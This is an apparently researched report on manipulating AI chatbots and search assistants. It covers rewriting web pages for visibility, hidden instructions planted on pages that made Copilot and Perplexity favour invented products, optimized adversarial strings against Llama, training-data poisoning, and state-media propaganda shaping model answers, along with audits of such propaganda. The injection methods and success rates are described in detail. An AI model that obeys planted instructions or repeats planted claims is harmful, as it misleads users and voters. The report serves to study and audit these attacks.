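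An unedited page scored 19.3 out of 100 on average. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, smoother prose to 24.7 and references to 24.6. An authoritative tone made no significant difference. Repeating search keywords, an old technique in search engine optimization (SEO), lowered the score to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, a relative gain about half as large. The study came closest to politics in its breakdown by topic, where statistics worked best for questions about law and government, debates and matters of opinion.

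The rewriting model sometimes added evidence of its own. The visibility of a page about robots in the workplace rose 65.5% after the model added a claim, absent from the original, that their use had risen 70%. Because visibility is measured by counting words, an invented statistic raises the score as much as a real one.

A page's visibility in an answer is also a poor guide to whether it changed the answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) came closer to measuring that effect in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages on both sides, and recorded which side the models took. A page's relevance to the question mattered far more than its style. References and a confident tone made no difference or slightly hurt. This seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, but a chatbot can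 cite a page full of quotations and sources without taking its side. The findings of Wan and colleagues are therefore more relevant to anyone who wants a chatbot to recommend a candidate.

Nestaas and colleagues also found that planted text worked better when it closely echoed the user's request for a camera. The promoted camera was then the only one in 36% of answers, compared with 0–9% for other wordings.

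Later work suggests that rewriting pages kept working as models improved. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) extracted rules about what generative search engines favour and rewrote pages to fit them. Across three datasets and several of that year's leading models, this beat earlier GEO methods, and it helped even pages that started with little visibility. *E-GEO* (2025) tested shopping queries on five systems. It compared fifteen hand-written recipes for rewriting a product page with recipes that a program had improved by trial and error. The program's recipes did much better and converged on a common strategy that worked across products and systems, so a seller may not need a separate page for each chatbot.

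### Text that tells the model what to do

A page can also carry text meant to control the model directly, which in the most technical version looks like nonsense. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama 2, an open model, a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. An algorithm adjusted a string of characters in one machine's description, one token at a time, to make the model more likely to list that machine first. A $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended reached first place within 100 rounds of adjustment.

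The effect depended on the order in which the products were listed. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials. A string for an $89 machine that usually came second lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Tuning the strings on shuffled lists fixed most of this, but the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which closed chatbots do not provide. A seller would have to tune the string on an open model and hope that it also worked on the closed one.

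Planting plain-language instructions requires no such access. Pfrommer and colleagues had one model write a passage, check how it changed another model's ranking, and revise it. They did this for the lowest-ranked product in each of 50 categories. With eight products in each list, the average gain was 3.4 places on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 on the newer GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 on Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo had mostly ignored ordinary page text, but planted instructions changed its rankings more than they changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

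The passages written for GPT-4 Turbo also raised products by 2.9 places in the rankings of a Perplexity model with web access. The researchers repeated the passage 15 times on each page and gave the model the links, so the experiment tested reading and synthesis but not search.

Nestaas and colleagues tested finished search products. They put 50 pages about invented products on their own website and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between their cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without a hidden instruction on its page and 59.4% of the time with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

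The instruction could be on a different page from the product. In a test with invented newspapers, a separate page got Copilot to cite one newspaper and ignore the rest in up to 25% of attempts, while direct attacks in other tests succeeded 95–100% of the time. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot did not mention the page containing the instruction, so an auditor who followed the citations would have missed it. The attack worked most often when that page was the last one Copilot read, whereas ordinary product pages in the experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues did better near the beginning.

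Nestaas and colleagues mostly told the chatbots to search the team's own site, to keep their fake content out of other people's results. In one test, they skipped that instruction and added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, a page on a code-sharing site that already ranked near the top in searches for the lab. Copilot and Perplexity then repeated the footnote's claim that GitHub was the most reliable source about the lab, and often left out the lab's main website.

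All of these systems date from 2024, and companies have had time to respond. Microsoft acknowledged the problem that year and began adding protections. In the 2025 tests of rule-based rewriting, ordinary edits worked better than adversarial text on leading models. *E-GEO* found that one clause in the system's prompt, flagging questionable content, made overt manipulation a disadvantage, and that its automatically improved recipes then moved towards prose that looked honest. Hidden instructions are probably less effective than they were, but this doesn't show that today's chatbots ignore them. In 2026 Microsoft found instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so companies evidently still thought them worth trying.

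### Repetition, and two tests on the live web

A publisher can also post the same claim many times. More copies give the search system more chances to select one, and several matching pages can look like independent confirmation. There is less controlled evidence that volume helps than there is for the other techniques. Zou and colleagues used five texts per question, but the later attack needed only one, which suggests that good wording can make up for a smaller number of texts, at least in a closed database.

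In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a joke article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He had also invented a list of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When his interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI summary described two of the officers.

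Germain's site had little traffic, and he used no hidden text. But Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed no search interest in the subject he chose, so his page had almost nothing to compete with.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider made the next attempt, which had to compete with Germain's claim. Her article ranked her first in a supposed later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks the main reason was that several pages now supported his version, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking to say it was false. This is only his explanation of a single failure, but if he is right, a debunking can strengthen a planted claim by adding to the pages that mention it.

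In a test by Caucus AI, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. Chatbots already rely on the site, which accounted for 12.3% of the 3,481 links in their answers to election questions in *AI and Elections*, a study by the US democracy group States United. Caucus AI concluded that candidates can insert information "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching", according to The Straits Times. The newspaper reports only one time, with no range or number of edits, so the test suggests that such speed is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

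"Unvetted" is also too strong, because Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism quickly. They might remove a crude edit before it reaches a chatbot, and if they correct it later, the chatbot's answers should recover about as quickly as they changed. An accurate but flattering edit to a minor candidate's article is more likely to survive.

Of the three techniques, persuasive text has the best support on recent systems, with experiments from 2025 and a live success in 2026. The evidence for repetition is a single suggestive episode.

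### When every rival does the same

Nearly all of these gains went to the only optimized page in the set. But a consultant can sell GEO to opposing candidates, and because visibility is a share of a fixed total, any page that gains visibility takes it from the others.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. The table gives the change in visibility by the page's original position on Google.

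| Position on Google | References added | Quotations added | Statistics added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.3% | −22.9% | −20.6% |
| 2 | +2.5% | −7.0% | −3.9% |
| 3 | +20.4% | +3.5% | +8.1% |
| 4 | +15.5% | +25.1% | +10.0% |
| 5 | +115.1% | +99.7% | +97.9% |

The researchers welcome this as help for small publishers who cannot match the links and reputation of large ones. The gain looks bigger than it is if fifth-placed pages start with small shares. A page that goes from 8% of an answer to 16% has doubled its visibility but still supplies less than a sixth of the text. Some small publishers also run unreliable sites. Google's ranking partly reflects reputation, which counts for less if every page is full of references and statistics. The experiment never left the first-placed page unchanged while the others changed, so it does not show how much visibility a well-ranked publisher would lose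 by not adapting its page.

Competition with hidden instructions is worse because it also reduces the total number of recommendations. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained an attack. A seller got more recommendations by attacking, however many rivals were already doing so. But when all four attacked, each did worse than if none had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. Such a refusal doesn't help someone buying a camera, though it might be better than naming a favourite in an election.

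Sellers can also target a competitor by claiming, on a page that a chatbot reads, that the competitor's site is unsafe. Traditional SEO offers few ways to lower a competitor's search ranking.

### From obscure subjects to famous ones

Most GEO studies keep the set of pages constant while they change the wording of one of them, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) observes. This makes the effect of the wording easy to measure, but it leaves out the search. The chance that a planted page changes an answer is roughly

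P(search selects the page) × P(answer changes, given that the model reads it)

and the experiments mostly estimate the second factor. The hidden instruction on Copilot, for example, was worth 25.4 percentage points when the chatbot was certain to find the page. If an ordinary search turned up the page for one shopper in a hundred, the gain across all shoppers would be about a quarter of a point.

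Both factors probably fall as a subject becomes better known. A page about a famous senator competes with thousands of others for a handful of places, and the model has already learned a lot about the senator in training. GPT-4 Turbo stuck to familiar brands, which suggests that this knowledge can outweigh a page's content. Germain gives similar advice to users. He trusts AI on Plato, where countless sources agree, but not on product recommendations, breaking news or local businesses.

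Little reliable material exists about a first-time candidate for a state legislature, as with the local business. Researchers call such a subject a data void. The hot-dog ranking filled one, so its success is fair evidence that a planted page could change what chatbots say about obscure candidates, new products and freshly invented scandals. It provides very little evidence about whether a planted page could do the same for a sitting president.

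None of the ranking experiments used candidates or parties. Political questions could be harder to influence if developers handle them differently, and developers can change this handling without notice. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study of election answers, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election searches in private browsing mode and showed only links. A planted page could no longer affect a summary in that mode, but it could still appear among the links.

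## Traces of state media in training data and model answers

In the experiments on training data, researchers chose what to plant and how much. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied text that a government had already put into circulation, to find out whether it affects what ChatGPT and Claude tell users. Outsiders cannot remove state media from a commercial model's training data and retrain the model, so the paper combines six studies that address the question indirectly. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

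China is a convenient case to study because researchers can trace some of its news to scripts that central authorities send to newspapers. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping, and called the collection state-coordinated media.

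### State text in an open dataset

The team first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, for passages that also appear in the state collection. A web page counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences overlapped with those of a state article. Human coders checked a sample of pairs and judged that, even just above the cutoff, at least 85.6% involved copying. Of about 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched.

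Documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched far more often, at rates from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather stayed close to the average. The higher figures are more relevant to political answers, since a model presumably learns about Xi mostly from pages that mention him.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That ratio counts any page that shares text with state media, but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own domain. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state text, the ratio fell to about 12 to one, which is a fairer figure and still a large imbalance. Their popular summary, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), gives only the 41-to-one figure.

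Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. Official wording has spread across the Chinese web, so a developer who blocked every government site and newspaper would still collect most of it.

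### What commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so matches in CulturaX do not prove that ChatGPT or Claude learned from the same text. Researchers can get indirect evidence from memorization tests, in which they give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it produces the rest.

Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the reply with the real ending:

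distance = character changes needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text

A phrase counted as memorized if the distance was below 0.4. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. A stricter limit of 0.2 cut the rate for state phrases by about half.

These percentages do not measure how much of the training data is state media. The team chose phrases that models were likely to memorize, and models memorize little of their training text. The paper cites an estimate that a 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 1% of the text it was trained on. A close completion is therefore good evidence that a phrase was in a model's training data, but a failed completion is only weak evidence that it was not.

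A model might also complete a phrase because only one ending makes sense. To check this, the researchers looked at how each opening continued in about 9.5 million web documents. They found a single ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases but only 6.47% of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The researchers attribute the models' recall of state phrases to how often state media repeat them, but in the same sample the median state opening appeared 89 times and the median ordinary one 3,469 times. Perhaps commercial developers strip out the website boilerplate that makes up many ordinary phrases, or their datasets contain more state text than CulturaX does. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

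Official slogans appear all over the Chinese web, so a model could know one without having read any scripted articles. The researchers therefore took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. In roughly 32,000 attempts, the five models completed a passage 50 times, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of these completions. The success rate was tiny, but the aim was only to show that the models had been trained on some longer state texts, and several of the completions are too close to the originals to be guesses.

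### Extra training on scripted news

A model that can finish a sentence praising the Communist Party might still criticise the party when someone asks about it. To test whether state text changes answers, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, each on one of three collections. These were scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a random sample of Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. They then gave each copy the same short post-training in English.

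After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked about China in Chinese, where 50% would have meant no difference. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web pages also made answers friendlier to the government, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called China's system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country".

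The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some characters with Chinese. English answers changed less. The team found the same overall pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the training text, but the training was unlike that of a commercial model. One of Nature's referees objected that the team had trained a small model on almost nothing but propaganda, whereas commercial datasets mix it with neutral and critical text. The scripts also came last in training, and later text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues accept both limits and say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the shift towards the government became smaller, so commercial post-training may remove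 more of it.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media influence commercial models in the same way, those models' answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language the model had used. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

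The team then used language models as judges to cover more questions and more models. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Larger models may have learned more from the Chinese text in their training data.

Because questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, the team repeated the comparison with 822 questions and requests about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again friendlier in Chinese. In a sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about 30% of users wanted information or an opinion, while nearly half wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document.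 A slant could therefore also reach people who read these texts but never used a chatbot.

These comparisons use finished commercial products, which addresses the main weakness of the Llama experiment. However, nobody outside the companies knows what caused the difference between the languages. The Llama experiment provides some evidence about the cause, since adding state text produced the same kind of gap.

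### Could ordinary patriotism explain the gap?

Even without censorship, people may write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do. Chinese text would then be friendlier to China than English text, and a model would pick up the difference. The Llama experiment suggests that this explains part of the effect, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model friendlier to the government. But those pages come from a censored internet, so they can't show what Chinese writers would say if they were free to criticise.

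The comparison of 37 countries is a better test. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy could plausibly affect most of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

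For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be friendlier to those in power than answers in English. For the freest countries, the two differed little, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. Patriotism alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should also have produced friendlier answers about Denmark in Danish and about Norway in Norwegian.

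Another possibility is that models are less critical of everyone in languages they know poorly. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The link with press freedom generally disappeared, although the languages of less free countries produced somewhat friendlier answers about China. The main pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

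The results for Russia and North Korea also fit state influence better than patriotism. On questions about those two countries, the judges preferred the Chinese answer in 53.5–77.8% of comparisons, depending on the country and model. State media that treat friendly governments gently could explain kinder descriptions of Kim Jong Un's government, which Chinese patriotism does not obviously explain.

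Even so, the comparison is a correlation among 37 countries, only ten of which are in the index's two lowest categories. Countries without a free press also differ from the others in wealth, how much people write online and sometimes how popular their governments are. State control is the best explanation for China, where the researchers found the text in a dataset, got models to recite some of it and reproduced the shift by training on it. For Turkmenistan or Vietnam, their only evidence is the shift in the models' answers.

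English is not a neutral baseline either. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs* (2026) argues that American institutions have filled English-language sources with their own myths, for example about George Washington. This doesn't undermine the finding that answers vary with press freedom, but it means that a difference between answers in two languages doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

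### Reruns on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. So the team repeated several of the studies on models that were current in spring 2026.

*Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports that all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, gave friendlier answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Two years of other improvements to the models had not removed the pattern. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) across countries between press freedom and pro-government answers.

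Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favorable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers already praised the Chinese system. In comparisons between models, it was the most pro-China in both languages. DeepSeek must follow Chinese rules on what models may say, so this slant could have arisen without any influence from web text.

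Refusals complicate the comparison with the original results because the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which it had not done in the paper. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about other countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, results from the remaining questions may understate or exaggerate the slant.

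Messing also found that newer models completed state phrases at much higher rates. Part of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, while the older ones could write only 64. The scoring program looked for the expected ending anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply had more chances to contain it. Larger models tend to memorize more, but these figures do not cleanly measure how much more.

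The same team did these reruns, so they are not independent confirmation. The Nature referee questioned the paper's originality because other researchers had already found that chatbots answer political questions differently in different languages. The referee also considered the main result unsurprising, given how language models learn from their training data. The paper's newer contribution is linking the difference between languages to state-controlled text.

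### From unintended influence to deliberate attempts

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was probably unintended. Chinese officials scripted articles for newspaper readers, and AI companies later collected them along with the rest of the web, so a slanted answer is not evidence of a poisoning campaign. According to Good Authority, the team has no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence language models, but expects them to try if they are not already doing so.

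The findings suggest that a broad political slant can survive in commercial products, which is encouraging for somebody who wants to influence a model. Nobody has yet planted such a slant in a controlled pretraining experiment and followed it into a finished assistant. But this slant came with 3.1 million matching documents in one dataset and a government that could order newspapers to print its words for years. That government could also censor critics, which an outside activist or company cannot do. The 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor are therefore a poor guide to how many a campaign of this kind would need.

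Waight and colleagues expect influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently and writes in a language that is rare in training data and concentrated in one country. People running a deliberate campaign could choose such a language. Far fewer documents might be enough to influence a model in Estonian than in English, although nobody has measured how many.

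A smaller study in the paper's supplement suggests that the concentration of a language's speakers in one country matters outside politics too. The team asked models when children should receive particular vaccines, using countries whose official schedules differ from the American one. GPT-4o gave a country's own schedule about 8% of the time if the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and almost 17% if it had 98%. Health ministries probably influenced these answers just by publishing advice. The American schedule was still the most common reply in every language, so a larger body of text from elsewhere can outweigh even an official source in a concentrated language.

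State media have another advantage because they are usually free to read. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the US think tank FDD, notes that many major Western outlets charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. Each publisher has good commercial reasons to do this, but together they leave government text with less competition.

### From the archive to the answer

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for material from Russian and Chinese influence operations. DFRLab, which investigates online propaganda, then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, the opening sentence of selected texts. A base model has had no post-training to turn it into an assistant, so it continues a text more readily than a chatbot would.

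DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The network gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. DFRLab's evidence does not establish its conclusion that this material will almost certainly skew future models. A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002% of it. That could affect what a model says about an obscure claim that few other sites discuss, but developers may filter the pages out. DFRLab could not test whether the model it examined had memorized the pages, because that model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of them existed.

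The researchers had more success with a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model recited nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archiving alone does not get a text into a model. That is correct in general, but the test doesn't show that Meta, Llama's developer, excluded the site. The pages may have appeared in the training data too few times for the model to memorize them.

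Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names, failed to get the text of its news pages into Common Crawl. Those pages load their text with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so it stored the pages without the articles. The network's press releases were written directly into the page code, so Common Crawl could read them. The model reproduced one almost word for word, an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. The same announcement also appeared on PR Newswire, a press-release distribution service, so the model may not have learned it from a Glassbridge site.

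The table shows how far each kind of material is known to have got.

| Material | In Common Crawl or a dataset built from it | Recited by a model | Evidence of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-coordinated media | 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX | 3% to almost 10% of selected phrases | Friendlier answers in Chinese; a similar shift in Llama after extra training |
| RT article on laboratories | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word | None |
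| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | No | None |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | No | None |
| CGTN press release | Readable text | Almost word for word | None |
| English-language Pravda pages | About 40,000 | Unknown, since most are newer than the model | None |

DFRLab did not ask the model questions about any of these subjects, so the last column is empty for all of its cases. A model that can recite the RT article when given its first sentence might still call the story false when a user asks about Ukrainian laboratories. Another model might repeat the story without being able to recite any article. The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu suggests this can happen, since most of the false answers did not include the planted figure. To find out whether Pravda's pages have entered a model's training, researchers would need a large base model trained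 on data from 2025 or later. They would still have to question it about the network's claims to find out whether it repeats them.

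## Audits of chatbots for planted political falsehoods

Auditors send a fixed set of questions to a deployed chatbot and classify its answers. Several teams have done this to test whether commercial chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network, whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

### A news network with few readers

The network's websites pose as independent news outlets but copy their material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. Counts of its websites range from about 150, in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, to nearly 300, in Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot and the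 fake Meloni quotes*.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Yet in November 2023 its sites averaged only 31,000 visits a month. The main reason to think the articles are meant for machines is that the network publishes so many for so few readers. The nonprofit named the suspected tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with content so that models will train on it or retrieve it.

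*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and write that the company has "confirmed" that the Moscow-based network targets chatbots rather than human readers.

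That claim is too strong. Dougan's talk is evidence that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but the network's founder is a different man, Yevgeny Shevchenko from Crimea. Its first websites date from 2013, when there were no chatbots worth grooming. An automated copying operation is also cheap, and a huge article count may please whoever pays for it even if nobody reads the articles. Machines are a plausible audience for the network, perhaps the most plausible one, but nobody has published an instruction or contract that shows they were the intended one.

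### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Less than seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller audit, published as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They entered each of 13 prompts four times into each of four chatbots, in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a falsehood.

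| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false claims spread by the network | 5 prompts taken from NewsGuard, 5 on obscure Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
| Answers that repeated the falsehood | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
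| Results for each chatbot | Not published | Published |
| Full prompts and coding rules | Not published | Published |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the choice of questions. They say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. In their own audit, 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site. Fourteen of these were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and 20 were responses to prompts about obscure Pravda stories, such as detailed ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. No answer about the three widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

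But the choice of questions cannot explain the whole difference, because ten of the 13 prompts were narrow and five came from NewsGuard itself. Those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers in the audit had been among them, the rate for NewsGuard's prompts would have been 13%, well below 33%.

How the answers were coded probably explains some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as support only if it confirmed the false claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of mixing such answers with ones that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking. According to The Decoder, 48.2% of the answers fell into it, and another 18.2% were inconclusive. The dispute must therefore be about borderline answers, and outsiders cannot settle it without NewsGuard's prompts and coding rules.

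A more recent audit shows how much the failure rate can depend on how answers are coded. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large to questions about contested or false claims on pro-Kremlin sites. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Claude's failure rate is therefore 70% if any repetition counts as a failure, but about 20% if only presenting the claim as true counts.

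The two 2025 audits also tested different sets of chatbots at different times. NewsGuard included several products that Alyukov and colleagues left out. By the time of the later audit, NewsGuard had published its findings and journalists had written about them, which gave the chatbots new pages that called the claims false. Nobody has measured how much either difference affected the results.

The 5% figure is fragile. Every chatbot except Gemini nearly always gave the same verdict when the researchers repeated a prompt, so the 416 answers provide little more information than one answer for each of the 52 combinations of prompt and chatbot. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. A different set of four chatbots could easily have produced a rate several times higher or lower.

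Alyukov and colleagues describe most of the citations as harmless because the chatbots flagged the claims as unverified or disputed, but this is a little generous. Four of the 34 answers used Pravda links to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third treated the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which might lead a reader to conclude that two respectable outlets disagreed.

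NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. Alongside its audit, it launched a service that it sells to AI companies as protection against foreign influence operations. This is a reason to want to see the full prompts, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong. Alyukov and colleagues had no funding for their study and put their materials online.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, not because Russia has groomed them. They reason that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda in response to all kinds of questions, but the chatbots cited it only on narrow subjects where a web search finds little else.

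This prediction fits grooming through training data better than through retrieval. Pages planted for retrieval are most likely to work on obscure subjects, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking, so both explanations predict that citations will cluster on obscure questions.

Alyukov and colleagues also point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the same events. They would expect an operation that exploited data voids to concentrate on niche stories. This is good evidence against careful targeting, but a publisher that translates nearly everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without looking for them. Each page also costs so little that the publisher has little reason to be selective.

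An actor can also create a void by inventing an event, then fill it. Journalists do not normally report that an imaginary event didn't happen, so the inventor is at first the only source. Decode39 describes a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross the Tisza River into Hungary to avoid the draft. NewsGuard traced the claim to a Russian influence operation and found it on 11 Pravda sites, and Claude repeated it. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 such deaths on all the country's borders since February 2022, but a search for the supposed report would not necessarily find that figure. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create voids on purpose, but do not think Pravda does.

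An experiment by GDI suggests that such claims also reach chatbots through sources other than the network's websites. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, but for only one with it. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers without the list and 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the list, but agreement should have fallen sharply if the excluded sites were its only cause.

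Accurate coverage seems to help chatbots reject falsehoods. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers do not choose claims at random, so some of this difference may reflect the claims themselves. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. Some of the chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer.

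The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. A publisher that is trying to "groom" chatbots may be working in a data void, so both terms can apply to the same answer. The two sides still dispute whether Pravda's operators intend the effect and how much it matters. Alyukov and colleagues have a strong case on the second question, because the effect requires a user to ask something very specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards to then fail.

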